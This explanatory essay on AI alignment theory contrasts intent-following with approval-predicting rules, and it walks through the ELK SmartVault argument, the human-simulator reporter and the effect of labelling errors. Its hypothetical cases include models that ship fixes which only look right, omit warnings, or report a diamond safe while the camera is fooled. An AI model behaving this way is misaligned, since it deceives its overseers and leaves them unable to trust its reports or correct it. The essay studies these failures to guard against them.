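# Following intended meaning or predicting supervisor approval: two rules that fit the same training data

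## What are the two rules, and why can the training data not choose between them?

Language models learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Prediction alone makes a poor assistant, so developers train the model further on tasks such as answering questions, summarizing documents or repairing software, and a person or an automated system judges the results. The judge is reliable on some tasks but can be wrong without noticing on others. A model trained only on tasks with reliable judgements may have learned to do what the person giving the instruction means, or it may equally have learned to produce what the judge would endorse. Both rules give the same outputs in training, but their outputs differ on harder tasks, which are often the ones people most want help with.

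### Learning from labels and scores

Developers call this later stage fine-tuning, and it takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, people supply a good output, called a label, for each input. Gradient descent then changes the model's internal numbers in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the labels. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of labels. The model produces an output, the output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can come from people who compare answers, from a second model that imitates those people, or from a program such as a suite of software tests.

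The developer also cares about inputs that never came up in training, and a model generalizes when it does well on those too. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017), a textbook, illustrates the difficulty of generalizing with ten labelled points on a graph. Unless one assumes something about the function behind the points, such as that it is smooth, they give no information about the value at an eleventh. The formal version is the no free lunch theorem, which shows that no method can learn rules that carry over to unseen cases without assumptions about how the data arose. Every training method therefore has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

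*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an assistant that books flights for Alice. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether any of it is at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. The assistant learns weights of 1, −5 and 2, so it favors expensive night flights. Both sets of weights pick the same flights in the training choices but different ones in the test choices. The assistant then books flights Alice would not have chosen, even though all her training examples accurately reflected her wishes.

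Alice could fix this with one more example. If she chooses between two flights that differ only in price, her choice rules out the assistant's weights. No such example exists for the two rules considered here, and explaining why requires a few definitions.

### Principal, supervisor and the two rules

The *principal* is the person or body whose instructions the model should carry out. The *supervisor* is whoever or whatever scores the model's outputs in training, which may be the principal, a hired rater, a weaker model or a program. An automated supervisor is also called a *grader*. The principal and supervisor are often different parties, as when a company pays raters to score answers on behalf of its customers. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses "principals" in a similar way, to cover Anthropic itself, the operators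 who build products on the models, and the users. Anthropic wants Claude's helpfulness to reflect care for people's deeper interests and intentions, rather than naive instruction-following or pleasing the user. It presents this as an aim and concedes that a model's behaviour may fall short of it.

A *checkable task* is one on which the supervisor can reliably tell a good output from a bad one. Whether a task is checkable depends on the supervisor as much as on the task. Anyone can check that a list is in alphabetical order, but only a few hundred people can check a proof in some specialized areas of geometry. More time or better tools can also make a task checkable for a supervisor who couldn't check it before.

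*Intent-following* is the rule "do what the principal means, using all you know". *Approval-predicting* is the rule "produce what the supervisor would endorse on the evidence the supervisor will see". Here, a model "knows" something if the information shapes how it performs its tasks, even if it never puts the information into words. A "rule" is a pattern in what the model does across many inputs, and the model need not contain a sentence stating it.

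More training examples eliminate many unwanted rules. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay for lay readers, gives the example of training a model not to repeat superstitions. The model should answer that nothing happens when you break a mirror, and that anyone who thinks otherwise is superstitious. A few examples like this might teach it to give the same answer to every question, including one about sticking a fork in an electrical socket. Adding the socket question with its correct answer eliminates that rule. But "tell the truth" and "tell the questioner what the questioner thinks is true" both fit every example added this way, because the questioner marks the answers.

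In general, a training example can separate intent-following from approval-predicting only if the intended output differs from the one the supervisor would endorse. If the supervisor can see the difference, they endorse the intended output, and the two rules agree. If they cannot see it, the wrong output enters the training data labeled as correct. So no number of examples that the supervisor labels correctly can provide evidence against approval-predicting.

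In symbols, let D be a set of training data drawn only from checkable tasks, and ask how much more probable one rule is than the other once D is in:

P(intent | D) / P(approval | D) = [P(intent) / P(approval)] × [P(D | intent) / P(D | approval)]

Both rules predict D equally well, so the last ratio is 1 and the odds after training equal the odds before it. Gradient descent does not carry out this calculation, but its loss is also identical for the two rules, so only its inductive bias can favor one over the other. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) make the same point in *Eliciting latent knowledge* about a model that answers questions, and remark that it is not obvious which rule gradient descent would find.

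### Christiano's two policies

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, had drawn the contrast clearly earlier in 2021, while describing what he called a naive strategy for making AI systems safe. He did not claim the idea was new. Suppose a developer trains one system both to do a job, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world, using training questions that people can answer reliably. The developer hopes the system will also answer other questions correctly, including questions about what it has inferred while doing its job. For example, if the system buys a stock because it expects a merger, based on its inference that executives at the two companies have been talking for a month, it should report the talks to anyone who asks about them.

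A system following what Christiano named the *intended policy* answers honestly, to the best of its ability. A system following the *instrumental policy* gives good answers only because they bring a low loss, and its answers go bad wherever people cannot tell good ones from bad ones. The simplest form of this policy is predicting how a human would answer, but Christiano also meant it to cover other loss functions. Whatever loss function the developer chooses, a model might learn to output whatever does best by that function, which is close to what researchers now call reward-seeking. He distinguished this from deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so as to gain influence later, because a model can follow the instrumental policy without any further plan.

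The intended policy is intent-following applied to questions. The instrumental policy is approval-predicting, provided that "supervisor" can include a formula. After seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large share of the optimists expected some strategy to produce the intended policy in sufficiently capable models, while many AI alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project. His impression did not come from a survey, but it explains why he thought the question was worth isolating.

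### From questions to instructions

Most of the theory concerns question answering. Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* treats the choice between "answer honestly" and "predict how a human would answer" as a special case of a wider problem, which is that a model can have information nobody can readily check or extract. His *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* is about whether a model that answers honestly where people can check will also do so where they cannot. Questions are a good place to start because a factual question has an answer that does not depend on anyone's taste. Honest answers would also help with supervising other work, since a supervisor who can ask "does this change touch customer records?" and trust the reply can judge many tasks that were previously too hard to judge.

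Success with questions might still not carry over to instructions. In the discussion under *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano argued that honest reporting has one uniform intended behaviour, translating what the model has worked out into human terms, but that decisions have none. A model could use the same translation mechanism for every topic, whereas good decisions about databases and seating plans have no common method. A commenter doubted that this would help much, put the chance of a negative result in the proposed experiments above 80 per cent, and expected honesty to carry over somewhat better in translation tasks but not completely. Christiano replied that this was not clear to him and that experiments could settle it.

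An instruction also leaves more unsaid than a question does. If a principal writes "make the failing test pass", the model has to choose the means, and it can repair the program or weaken the test. The principal will have left some limits unstated because they seemed too obvious, such as not deleting a colleague's work or sending customer data to an outside service. And the model may find a problem that the instruction didn't mention, such as a security hole two files away. A principal who wants the program looked after would want to hear about it, but a supervisor who scores the finished repair won't notice that the warning is missing. An approval-predicting model can therefore go wrong by not mentioning the problem, even if everything it does say is true.

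### A worked example

For example, a company might use a model to repair its software, with an engineer as both principal and supervisor. The software has 1,100 faults, each with one right fix. For 1,000 of them, the engineer can read the proposed change, run the tests and know whether the fault is gone. The training data come only from these checkable tasks. The engineer approves the right fix every time, so both rules would produce the same 1,000 outputs.

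The engineer cannot check the remaining 100 faults. In 70 of them, the right fix also looks right. In the other 30, the engineer would approve a plausible wrong fix and reject the right one. In one of these 30, for example, a program might occasionally record a payment twice because two copies of it write to the database at the same moment. The right fix makes one copy wait for the other, which changes three files and slows the program a little. The wrong fix adds a short random pause, so the fault no longer appears in the engineer's tests but returns when the program gets busy.

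| Rule | Right, of 1,000 checkable | Endorsed, of 1,000 | Right, of 100 uncheckable | Endorsed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-following | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 70 |
| Approval-predicting | 1,000 | 1,000 | 70 | 100 |

The two rules give the same output on 1,070 of the 1,100 faults, or 97 per cent. On the 100 hard faults, the engineer is satisfied more often with the worse rule's output, so a company that compared two models by how often the engineer was satisfied would buy the worse one.

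The table assumes that the model knows all 100 right fixes. If ten of the 30 were too hard for the model as well, an intent-following model would probably get those wrong too, so a wrong output does not by itself show which rule the model follows. The table also leaves out faults for which the engineer would accept either fix. The approval-predicting rule does not determine an output for those faults, so the model's choice would depend on some other habit.

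### How much the supervisor gets to see

"Approval" is a loose word, and the example looks precise partly because it holds the meaning fixed. Suppose the figure of 30 is based on a half-hour review. The engineer would approve more wrong fixes after a glance at the summary, and fewer, perhaps 12, after a week's study.

Better reasoning goes only part of the way. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano defines the answer of an idealized human, who makes no errors of inference, to a question q after seeing observations ω:

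HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here s is a possible course of events, and O(s) is what the human would observe if s took place. The idealized human considers every course of events compatible with the observations, assigns each the correct probability, and answers based on those probabilities. This person makes no reasoning errors but can still be wrong, because two courses of events that produce the same observations get the same answer. For example, if the engineer sees only a test log, and the log looks the same with the random pause as with the proper fix, the engineer cannot tell which was used, even by reasoning flawlessly about the log.

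The gap between the two rules narrows when the supervisor has more information. In an earlier proposal, for systems that take whichever action their overseer would rate highest, Christiano argued that the overseer needs to know everything the system knows, but nothing beyond that. His example was a choice between two boxes, one with a diamond inside. If the overseer thinks for at least as long as the system and has at least as much evidence, the system can choose as well by predicting the overseer's opinion as by predicting where the diamond is. With an overseer this well informed, predicting approval comes very near to following intent. Some gap remains, because a hired rater who knows everything about the code is still not the customer, and a principal who learns a great deal may end up wanting something other than what they asked for.

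There are therefore many approval-predicting rules, which differ in how well informed a supervisor they predict, and on sufficiently easy tasks they all give the same output. The last words of the definition used here, "on the evidence the supervisor will see", specify which rule is meant. Developers can make supervisors better informed by giving them more time, better tools or AI assistance, and each improvement lets them check some tasks they couldn't check before. Christiano and colleagues considered several such improvements and found that, in the worst case, training could still produce a similar rule that predicts the better-informed supervisor. They were looking for any conceivable failure, so they didn't estimate how often real training would produce such a rule. Even so, 12 bad repairs in the example would be much better than 30.

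Predicting approval is also not a fault in itself, because an assistant can use the predictions to find out what someone wants. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) describes an assistant deliberately trained to predict whether the user will correct each draft, ask for clarification or accept it. For the draft it shows, the training target is the user's actual reply. For drafts it discards, a simulated user supplies the reply after the conversation has ended. The approval-predicting rule differs because it makes the supervisor's approval the goal, even when the model has information that would change the supervisor's mind. Finding a predictor of people's reactions inside a model would therefore not show which rule the model follows.

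### Tasks on which the principal has no clear intention

Intent-following has a problem too, because it assumes that the principal has a definite intention, and they may not have one for a task they do not understand. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024) observes that human intentions are not necessarily well formed or static, and that the information an AI provides can change what people want. The engineer may never have considered whether the payment program should favour speed or consistency when it cannot have both. If the model's explanation emphasises speed, the engineer may come to prefer speed.

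Christiano and colleagues handle this by counting a failure only when the answer is unambiguously wrong, the question is about something concrete that people readily understand, and the model has the information to answer correctly. Whether a diamond is still in its vault is such a question, even if nobody could understand how a thief removed it. The same restriction works for many instructions, because people tend to have definite intentions about results but vague ones, or none, about mechanisms. The engineer can definitely intend that each customer pay once without understanding how two copies of a program compete for a database.

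That keeps the two rules distinct for the double payment, and for any task where the principal would recognize the bad result on seeing it, but not for speed against consistency, where an intent-following model has no settled meaning to follow. In that case the model should probably ask, or choose something reversible and mention the choice. Anyone counting how often the rules disagree on real tasks would first have to exclude such cases, because an output that the supervisor likes and the principal never had a view about is not evidence of either rule.

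## How does the human-simulator argument work?

The vault with the missing diamond comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, where Christiano and colleagues turn the general worry about approval-predicting into an argument about one imaginary machine. "Latent knowledge" is what a model has worked out but does not show in its output. They describe a way to get at it by asking the model questions, then explain how the answers could be worthless even if every answer in training was right.

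### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that guards a diamond. A camera shows the owner the room. The building has many doors, traps and other moving parts, which work together in ways too complicated for the owner to control, so an AI system controls them. Its main part is a *predictor*, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show next if the system took those actions. People watch predicted videos and rate how good the outcome looks, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences for one whose predicted video should get a high rating, and carries it out.

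The owner only has to judge outcomes, so the system can use defences that no person would have thought of or could follow. But the system searches for plans that produce good-looking videos, so a plan that puts a convincing picture of the diamond in front of the camera can score as well as one that keeps the diamond in the room.

Adding more sensors or sending someone to look would make this harder. Christiano and colleagues favour such precautions but don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools all the sensors at once, or that overpowers the visitor and forges their report. They would also rather not keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

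"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes asking the predictor instead. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief puts a screen in front of the lens, its calculations must take the screen into account somewhere. An owner who asks "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and gets "no" can reject the plan without finding out how the thief would fool the camera.

To make this possible, the developer attaches a *reporter* to the predictor. This extra piece of network reads the predictor's internal calculations, takes a question in ordinary language and outputs an answer. It is trained on situations that people fully understand, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering with the camera is clumsy enough for anyone to notice. The developer hopes that a reporter that answers correctly here will also do so once a much stronger system runs the vault.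 This could work because the predictor has already computed what is happening, and putting that information into words may be the most natural way to answer.

### Two reporters with the same loss

Whether the hope is justified depends on how the predictor works inside. Christiano and colleagues consider a simple possibility, that it reasons with a Bayes net. This is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the ones that depend directly on it, and with probabilities for each dependence. For example, "a thief reaches the pedestal" might have an arrow to "the diamond is in the room", which has an arrow to "the video shows a diamond". Given the values of the observed variables, the net implies probabilities for all the others. The predictor fixes the actions and the first part of the video, works out probabilities for everything else, and outputs the ones for the second part of the video.

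The person who labels the training examples also reasons with a Bayes net, but a different one. They see the actions and both parts of the video, infer the rest, and answer using the variables the question is about.

The two nets may divide up the world differently. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". Converting the predictor's variables into the human's is easy in this case, because you can search the points for the diamond and then check which of the human's values covers that point. A reporter that does this conversion and answers from the result is a *direct translator*.

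The *human simulator* ignores nearly everything the predictor has worked out. It takes only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, and runs the human's inference on them. Let z stand for the predictor's conclusions, c for the dictionary that converts them into the human's variables, v for the whole video and a for the actions. The answers to a question q are then:

Direct translator: Answer(q, c(z))

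Human simulator: Answer(q, P(s | v, a))

As before, P(s | v, a) is the probability the human assigns to each course of events s, here given the video v and the actions a. The direct translator bases its answers on what the human should believe, while the human simulator bases its answers on what the human would believe.

Some invented numbers show how far apart these can be. Suppose the human thinks a certain plan has a 1 in 100 chance of losing the diamond, and that if a thief does take it, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the camera will still show a diamond. The video shows a diamond. By Bayes' rule, the human's probability that the diamond is gone is

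(0.01 × 0.001) / (0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000, so the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. The predictor, however, has worked out that the plan opens a maintenance port, through which a thief will feed the camera an old recording. It puts the chance that the diamond is gone at 99 per cent, and the direct translator answers accordingly. The human made no mistake in the arithmetic. The human's net simply has no variable for the port.

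The training data contain no cases like this one, because nobody could have labelled them with confidence:

| What happens | What the video shows | Label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trap stops the thief | Diamond on the pedestal | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| The thief walks out with the diamond | Empty pedestal | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The thief tapes a photograph over the lens and steals the diamond | A crooked photograph | Gone | Gone | Gone |
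| The thief feeds the camera an old recording and steals the diamond | Diamond on the pedestal | No example | Gone | Safe |

Both reporters match every label on the first three rows, so they have the same loss. (If the labeller sometimes got an answer wrong, the human simulator would reproduce the mistake and have the lower loss, but the main argument assumes perfect labels.) If training produces the human simulator, the owner gains nothing by asking it questions. It answers "safe" whenever the video would have convinced the owner anyway, so the search goes back to favouring plans that look safe on video but aren't.

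Many other reporters also fit the data, including one that answers correctly until 2022 and outputs "banana" from then on. Christiano and colleagues don't count these as counterexamples, because they expect ordinary techniques for discouraging needless complexity to deal with them. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because it applies the same procedure to every input, and that procedure is the one that produced the labels.

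### Builder and breaker

The exchange so far is one round of a game that the researchers play on paper. A *builder* proposes a training strategy. A *breaker* describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor works and how the humans answer questions. The builder says which reporter training should produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad one that it could produce instead. The builder may object that the breaker's situation is impossible or contradictory. If the objection fails, the builder has to abandon the strategy and think of another.

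The breaker does not have to show that the bad reporter is likely. Christiano explained this standard earlier in 2021, in *My research methodology*. He wanted algorithms for which nobody could tell a plausible story of serious failure, and he counted a story as plausible if it contradicted nothing he knew about the world. He thought that systems which learn from human ratings would probably tamper with cameras eventually, though he was far from certain and thought it might take a long time. The possibility was enough for him to look for a different algorithm.

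The standard excludes some stories. In one of his own, an AI simulated the world atom by atom and read its training data directly off the simulated computer. He later realized this was impossible because the computer running the simulation would have to be part of what it simulated. He changed the story so that the AI's model was somewhat lower-level than ours, or just alien to us, and the original difficulty came back.

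"Worst case" here means the worst case that anyone can coherently describe. Christiano and colleagues say they use such a strict test mainly because a method might work on systems about as capable as people and break down soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to invent a replacement. The test also speeds up their research, because they can discard several ideas on paper in the time it would take to try one in practice. Christiano put the chance that some strategy passes the test at perhaps 50 per cent.

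### Richer training data

One possible remedy is to have some of the labels come from a person who knows something that the video doesn't show, because the human simulator would get those examples wrong. Christiano and colleagues try three versions of this idea.

In the simplest version, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then supplies the labels. Suppose there are 100 weaknesses in the camera's software that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one, at least when the operator hasn't also fooled the predictor, so the two no longer have the same loss.

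The breaker replies with a better human simulator. It imitates someone with ordinary human knowledge who is far more thorough than the observer and checks as many of the 100 weaknesses as the reporter's capacity allows. If the predictor has noticed weakness number 9, this reporter can find it too. It will still miss an attack that relies on something people don't understand at all, such as an obscure fact about transistors that lets an attacker corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. No human operator could stage that attack on purpose, so there are no labels for it.

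The next version tries to teach people about transistors by giving them AI assistants that run experiments, suggest hypotheses and explain the results. Most proposals for training such assistants safely involve breaking hard questions into pieces that a person can check. Christiano and colleagues make the generous assumption that these proposals work and that the assistants are honest. An operator with this help can stage attacks that depend on new knowledge, and a reporter limited to the old human knowledge will fail on them.

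In this counterexample, the predictor gets its knowledge from gradient descent, while the humans get theirs from explanations they can follow. A given piece of knowledge may take far fewer resources to learn one way than the other. Christiano and his co-authors compare a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. Training the second might take far more computation. If people don't have the resources to get enough explanation to catch up with the predictor, a reporter that simulates the best-informed human those resources allow will match every label and still miss some attacks.

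That reply depends on a limit on computation. A solution must use only a little more computation than training the predictor without safeguards, because the aim is to remove the economic incentive to skip them. A developer willing to use ten times as much could handle some of these cases, so the counterexample is weaker for a patient developer than for one in a race.

The last version, *imitative generalization*, uses gradient descent to improve the humans' own model. A computer searches for the changes to the human Bayes net that would let people predict the videos best. If this works, people end up with the best model they can get with the available resources, and explanation no longer limits how good it is. The technique was speculative, but the builder again gets the benefit of the doubt.

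The best model for predicting videos may not have any variable for "diamond" or "robber". Someone who adopted it might be able to predict every pixel without knowing whether the diamond was in the room, so they couldn't label the video even though they had all the information.

### Matching two models of the world

An ontology is the set of things and categories that a model uses to describe the world. *Ontology identification* means finding which parts of one model correspond to the familiar things in another. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes learning this mapping between an AI's model and a human's as the core difficulty.

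The standard example of a mismatch between an AI's concepts and a human's is an AI that thinks in terms of atoms and a human who thinks in terms of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues use it because it is simple, but they doubt that real mismatches will be this neat. They also suspect that this one would be fairly easy to translate. An AI might instead forecast events from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. They worry most about models whose workings don't break down into anything a person would recognize as a concept. When they wrote, researchers could identify some of the structures inside large language models, but many others were still unidentified.

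There may still be a right answer. Suppose aliens are simulating our universe and give us the program, along with software that turns its state into a video of us walking around. Working out the program ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. Once we had it, we might need only a few years to discover which parts of it correspond to chairs and people, and the right match might be obvious when we found it.

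If people could recognize the right match, they could in principle describe what they were checking for and train a reporter to meet that description. But nobody had a description that would work for any model the breaker might propose. Searching for the reporter whose answers look right to people can also produce another human simulator, one that uses the best model people can understand. Christiano and colleagues therefore turned from the data to the reporter itself. They considered penalizing reporters that are too complicated or compute too much, but found counterexamples to these penalties too. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up half of the remaining problem or a twentieth of it. They thought much of the rest would come from predictors that had learned to pursue goals or run learning processes of their own.

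Other people then proposed solutions in a two-month competition. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge), it drew 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The organizers grouped the main families of proposals by the counterexample that defeats them. Some entries contained ideas new to the organizers, but most explored approaches they had already considered. This is some evidence that they hadn't missed an easy solution, although two months is a short time for a problem of this kind.

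The Alignment Research Center's research has since shifted focus. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers describes a programme that mainly aims to use a network's internal numbers to calculate how often it would do something unacceptable, without waiting for an example. A method for noticing when an output looks good for the wrong reasons would apply directly to the SmartVault, but it is "mostly on the back burner", and the researcher says nobody has yet managed to state the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture.

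### Tidy diagrams and messy networks

A machine-learning engineer would probably object first that real neural networks won't contain a neat Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agree, but argue that a strategy meant to work for every predictor ought to work for this simple one, where it is clear what an honest reporter would do. It would be strange if honesty were achievable only with a messier predictor. They also expect real networks to do some of their reasoning in similar steps, alongside many other kinds of computation.

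Christiano wrote in *My research methodology* that he had not come across any safety technique that works because a model is complicated. People are more likely to be able to read some part of a larger, messier network, but less likely to be able to read all of it.

This seems a good enough answer to someone who claims a method is guaranteed to work. It is a weaker answer to someone who claims only that a method will work for the next few years, because messiness may affect when the problem arises. Christiano and colleagues concede this and give a deliberately crude example. A method that stops working for Bayes nets above a billion parameters might keep working up to a trillion in a real network, since most of the network's parameters would not belong to a single unified model. A thousandfold delay makes no difference in the builder-and-breaker game, but it could matter a great deal to a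 developer.

### Possible failures and likely ones

The argument doesn't estimate how likely any outcome is, though a developer about to train a reporter will want to know. Christiano and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the simple strategy, training on questions people can answer with confidence, will fail in practice. They think the worst-case work is still useful because it identifies failures for experimenters to look for and provides alternatives to try if the simple strategy fails.

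Researchers with more practical aims have kept the distinction but dropped the worst-case standard. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for instance, describes a method that trains a language model under supervision of varying quality and includes the quality in the input. The method is meant to let the deployed model produce what an "ideal" evaluator would want. A breaker would point out that no training example came from an ideal evaluator, so the model might learn only to predict the best of the real ones. That possibility would disqualify the method as a worst-case solution, but it is little evidence about whether the method usually helps.

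### Answers that are true only under a contrived dictionary

Even if a developer could guarantee that the reporter was a translator and not a human simulator, it might still use the wrong dictionary. Suppose a predictor tracks three yes-or-no facts: whether the diamond is on the pedestal, whether the scale under the pedestal shows the right weight, and whether the camera feed is live. These facts have eight possible combinations, but only four occur in training, because there the scale shows the right weight exactly when the diamond is on the pedestal.

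A dictionary for the phrase "the diamond is safe" assigns yes or no to each combination. The training labels settle four of these answers and leave the other four open, so 2⁴ = 16 dictionaries fit the data perfectly. One of them bases its answer on the diamond, and another bases it on the scale. A reporter that uses the scale dictionary will report that the diamond is safe even after a thief has swapped it for a stone of the same weight. This reporter accurately reports something the predictor has computed, without imitating anybody, and its answer is true if "the diamond is safe" means that the scale shows the right weight.

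Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, is true under some interpretation as long as the sentences don't contradict one another. A large predictor has so many internal variables that a huge number of interpretations of them could match the labels by accident. Training a reporter only to agree with the labels does not favor the intended interpretation over these.

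Asking more kinds of question, such as what the scale reads or whether anyone has touched the diamond, would rule out many of the contrived dictionaries if the reporter had to use the same dictionary for every answer. A reporter could still get around this by making up a new dictionary for each question. Christiano and colleagues accept that when a human concept corresponds to something very complicated inside the predictor, a reporter can easily invent the structure people hope to find. They have no precise definition of a correct dictionary. Their rough idea is that the predictor's model and the human's model both predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way, and that the correct dictionary translates from the predictor's model to reality, and from there to the human's model.

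Examining the predictor's internal workings might settle some cases. The diamond variable should change when a thief lifts the diamond, whatever happens to the scale, and the predictor should use it to forecast what a visitor to the room would see. But researchers who study networks this way also have to decide which of several interpretations is correct, so they face much the same problem. A contrived dictionary also complicates any experiment on real models, because a reporter that never learned to predict its supervisor can still give a wrong answer that the supervisor would have endorsed.

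## Does it help if the supervisor never makes a mistake?

The human-simulator argument assumes that every training label is correct. Real supervisors get some labels wrong, and the effect depends on whether a model can predict which ones. Predictable mistakes favour the approval-predicting rule, because it reproduces them and intent-following does not. If every label is correct, the approval-predicting rule loses this advantage, but the labels still don't favour intent-following because both rules fit them equally well.

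### What wrong labels cost

Suppose the engineer from the software company labels 10,000 proposed changes "works" or "doesn't work" and gets 200 of them wrong, an error rate of 2 per cent. For each change, the model assigns a probability to each label. A common loss function is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model assigned to the label the engineer chose. The loss is one bit if p is 50 per cent and zero if p is 100 per cent.

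An intent-following model might know the right answer every time, and also know that the engineer errs 2 per cent of the time, but have no way to foresee when. It does best by putting 98 per cent on the right answer. Its average cost per label is then

0.98 × log₂(1/0.98) + 0.02 × log₂(1/0.02) ≈ 0.0286 + 0.1129 ≈ 0.141 bits

which comes to 1,414 bits over all 10,000 labels. A model that predicts the engineer perfectly, mistakes included, pays nothing.

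The perfect predictor may be the more complicated rule, though, and a fair comparison has to account for that too. One way is to add the number of bits needed to describe each rule to the number needed to encode the labels using that rule, and prefer the rule with the smaller total. If the perfect predictor takes k more bits to describe than intent-following, its total is smaller whenever k is less than 1,414. In terms of the earlier odds, the labels and the difference in complexity together favour it by a factor of 2^(1,414 − k).

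At eight bits a character, 1,414 bits is about 177 characters of plain text. "The engineer approves any change that passes the tests" takes 54 characters. A neural network doesn't store its rules in English, so this is only a rough guide to how little fits in 1,414 bits. Still, if the mistakes have a simple cause, a rule that includes the cause could easily be worth its extra length.

The calculation assumes that gradient descent adds up description lengths, when at best it behaves roughly as if it did. It also assumes that a model can predict the engineer perfectly, which no real model will do. But a model that predicts only some of the mistakes can also beat the intent-following model. Suppose 180 of the mistakes fall among 300 changes to code in which two programs share a database, so the engineer is wrong 60 per cent of the time there, and the other 20 are scattered over the remaining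 9,700 changes. A model that includes these two error rates, and nothing else about the engineer, needs about 499 bits to encode the mistakes. It beats the intent-following model if including the rates adds fewer than 916 bits to its description.

If all 200 mistakes are random slips, however, neither rule predicts them, and both need 1,414 bits to account for them. Memorizing the mistakes doesn't help, because a list of the 200 wrong labels takes about as many bits as it saves. Random errors therefore make training less efficient without favouring either rule.

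Predictable errors matter more as the data grow. At the same error rate, the intent-following model would need about 141,000 bits to account for the errors in a million labels, while the description of the engineer's habits would stay the same length. If that description needs only 100 extra bits, very few errors are enough to make the approval-predicting model shorter overall. With 10,000 labels, it takes nine errors, because the intent-following model needs 94 bits to account for eight and 104 to account for nine.

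The comparison also leaves out other rules that fit the mistakes. A model could learn to give the right answer except on shared-database code, where it gives the opposite answer. This patched rule might be shorter than a full model of the engineer, and it would do less damage on new tasks because it goes wrong on only one kind of code. Training on these labels favours any rule that captures the pattern in the mistakes, whether or not the rule predicts a person.

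### Living with imperfect labels

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, traces the problem to how training labels are produced. In its example, a developer wants to teach an AI system to identify strawberries. A farm grows a strawberry, one person puts it on a pedestal, and a second person decides it is a strawberry and presses a button. The developer wants the system to learn about the strawberry, but the label records the button press. If the second person ever mistakes a plastic strawberry for a real one, the concept "what this person judges to be a strawberry" fits the data better than the concept "strawberry".

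Christiano and colleagues agree that, in one sense, a direct translator needs training data with no systematic errors. But they treat data quality as the lesser problem, because training could produce the human simulator even from perfect data. They point out that if a training method favoured the direct translator on perfect data, it would still do so with a small enough number of errors. Nobody can tell how small without knowing how strongly the method favours the direct translator.

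They suggest several ways to stay within this margin. A developer can generate a second answer to each question and penalize the model's answer only when a labeller is confident that it is clearly worse. Training then does not push the model to learn the labeller's arbitrary choices, such as a favourite wording. Another AI system can also point out ways the labeller might be wrong. Even if this often leaves the labeller too unsure to judge, it does no harm as long as enough confident judgements remain.

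The tolerable error rate also depends on how much data training needs. If 10,000 examples are enough to teach honest reporting, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is safe. Getting through a billion examples without a single error would require a rate of about 1 in a billion. Christiano and colleagues think this might be achievable with enough care, though perhaps too expensive to do for every example. They propose saving the extra care for labels that have an unusually large influence on the answers to questions where the two reporters disagree. The developer could recheck those labels or discard them.

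This should work well for a few slips. It would help less with the engineer's 180 mistakes about shared databases, because each of those labels has little influence on its own and the engineer would probably make the same mistakes if they checked again.

The method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* leaves the mistakes in the data and describes them to the model. In one experiment, a small language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right, and agreeing with a wrong answer sometimes earned a higher reward than rejecting it. Each prompt included a label for how suggestible the evaluator was. The researchers tested the model with a label it had never seen in training, for an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. It wrongly agreed with the user on 21.6 per cent of problems on average, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without labels and 47.6 per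 cent for one trained with shuffled labels. The 21.6 per cent average combines six training runs that worked well with three that failed.

The shuffled labels rule out the possibility that any extra text in the prompt would have helped. But the researchers had built the evaluator's weakness into the reward themselves, so they could describe it exactly. A company that doesn't know its engineer misjudges shared databases couldn't describe that weakness in a label.

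### Honesty and truth in a causal diagram

The rest of the argument assumes that developers solve all these problems and every label is right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can still turn out to be a human simulator. The proof uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with squares for decisions and diamonds for the reward, in addition to the usual circles for facts about the world. Arrows into a square show what information the decision-maker has when deciding.

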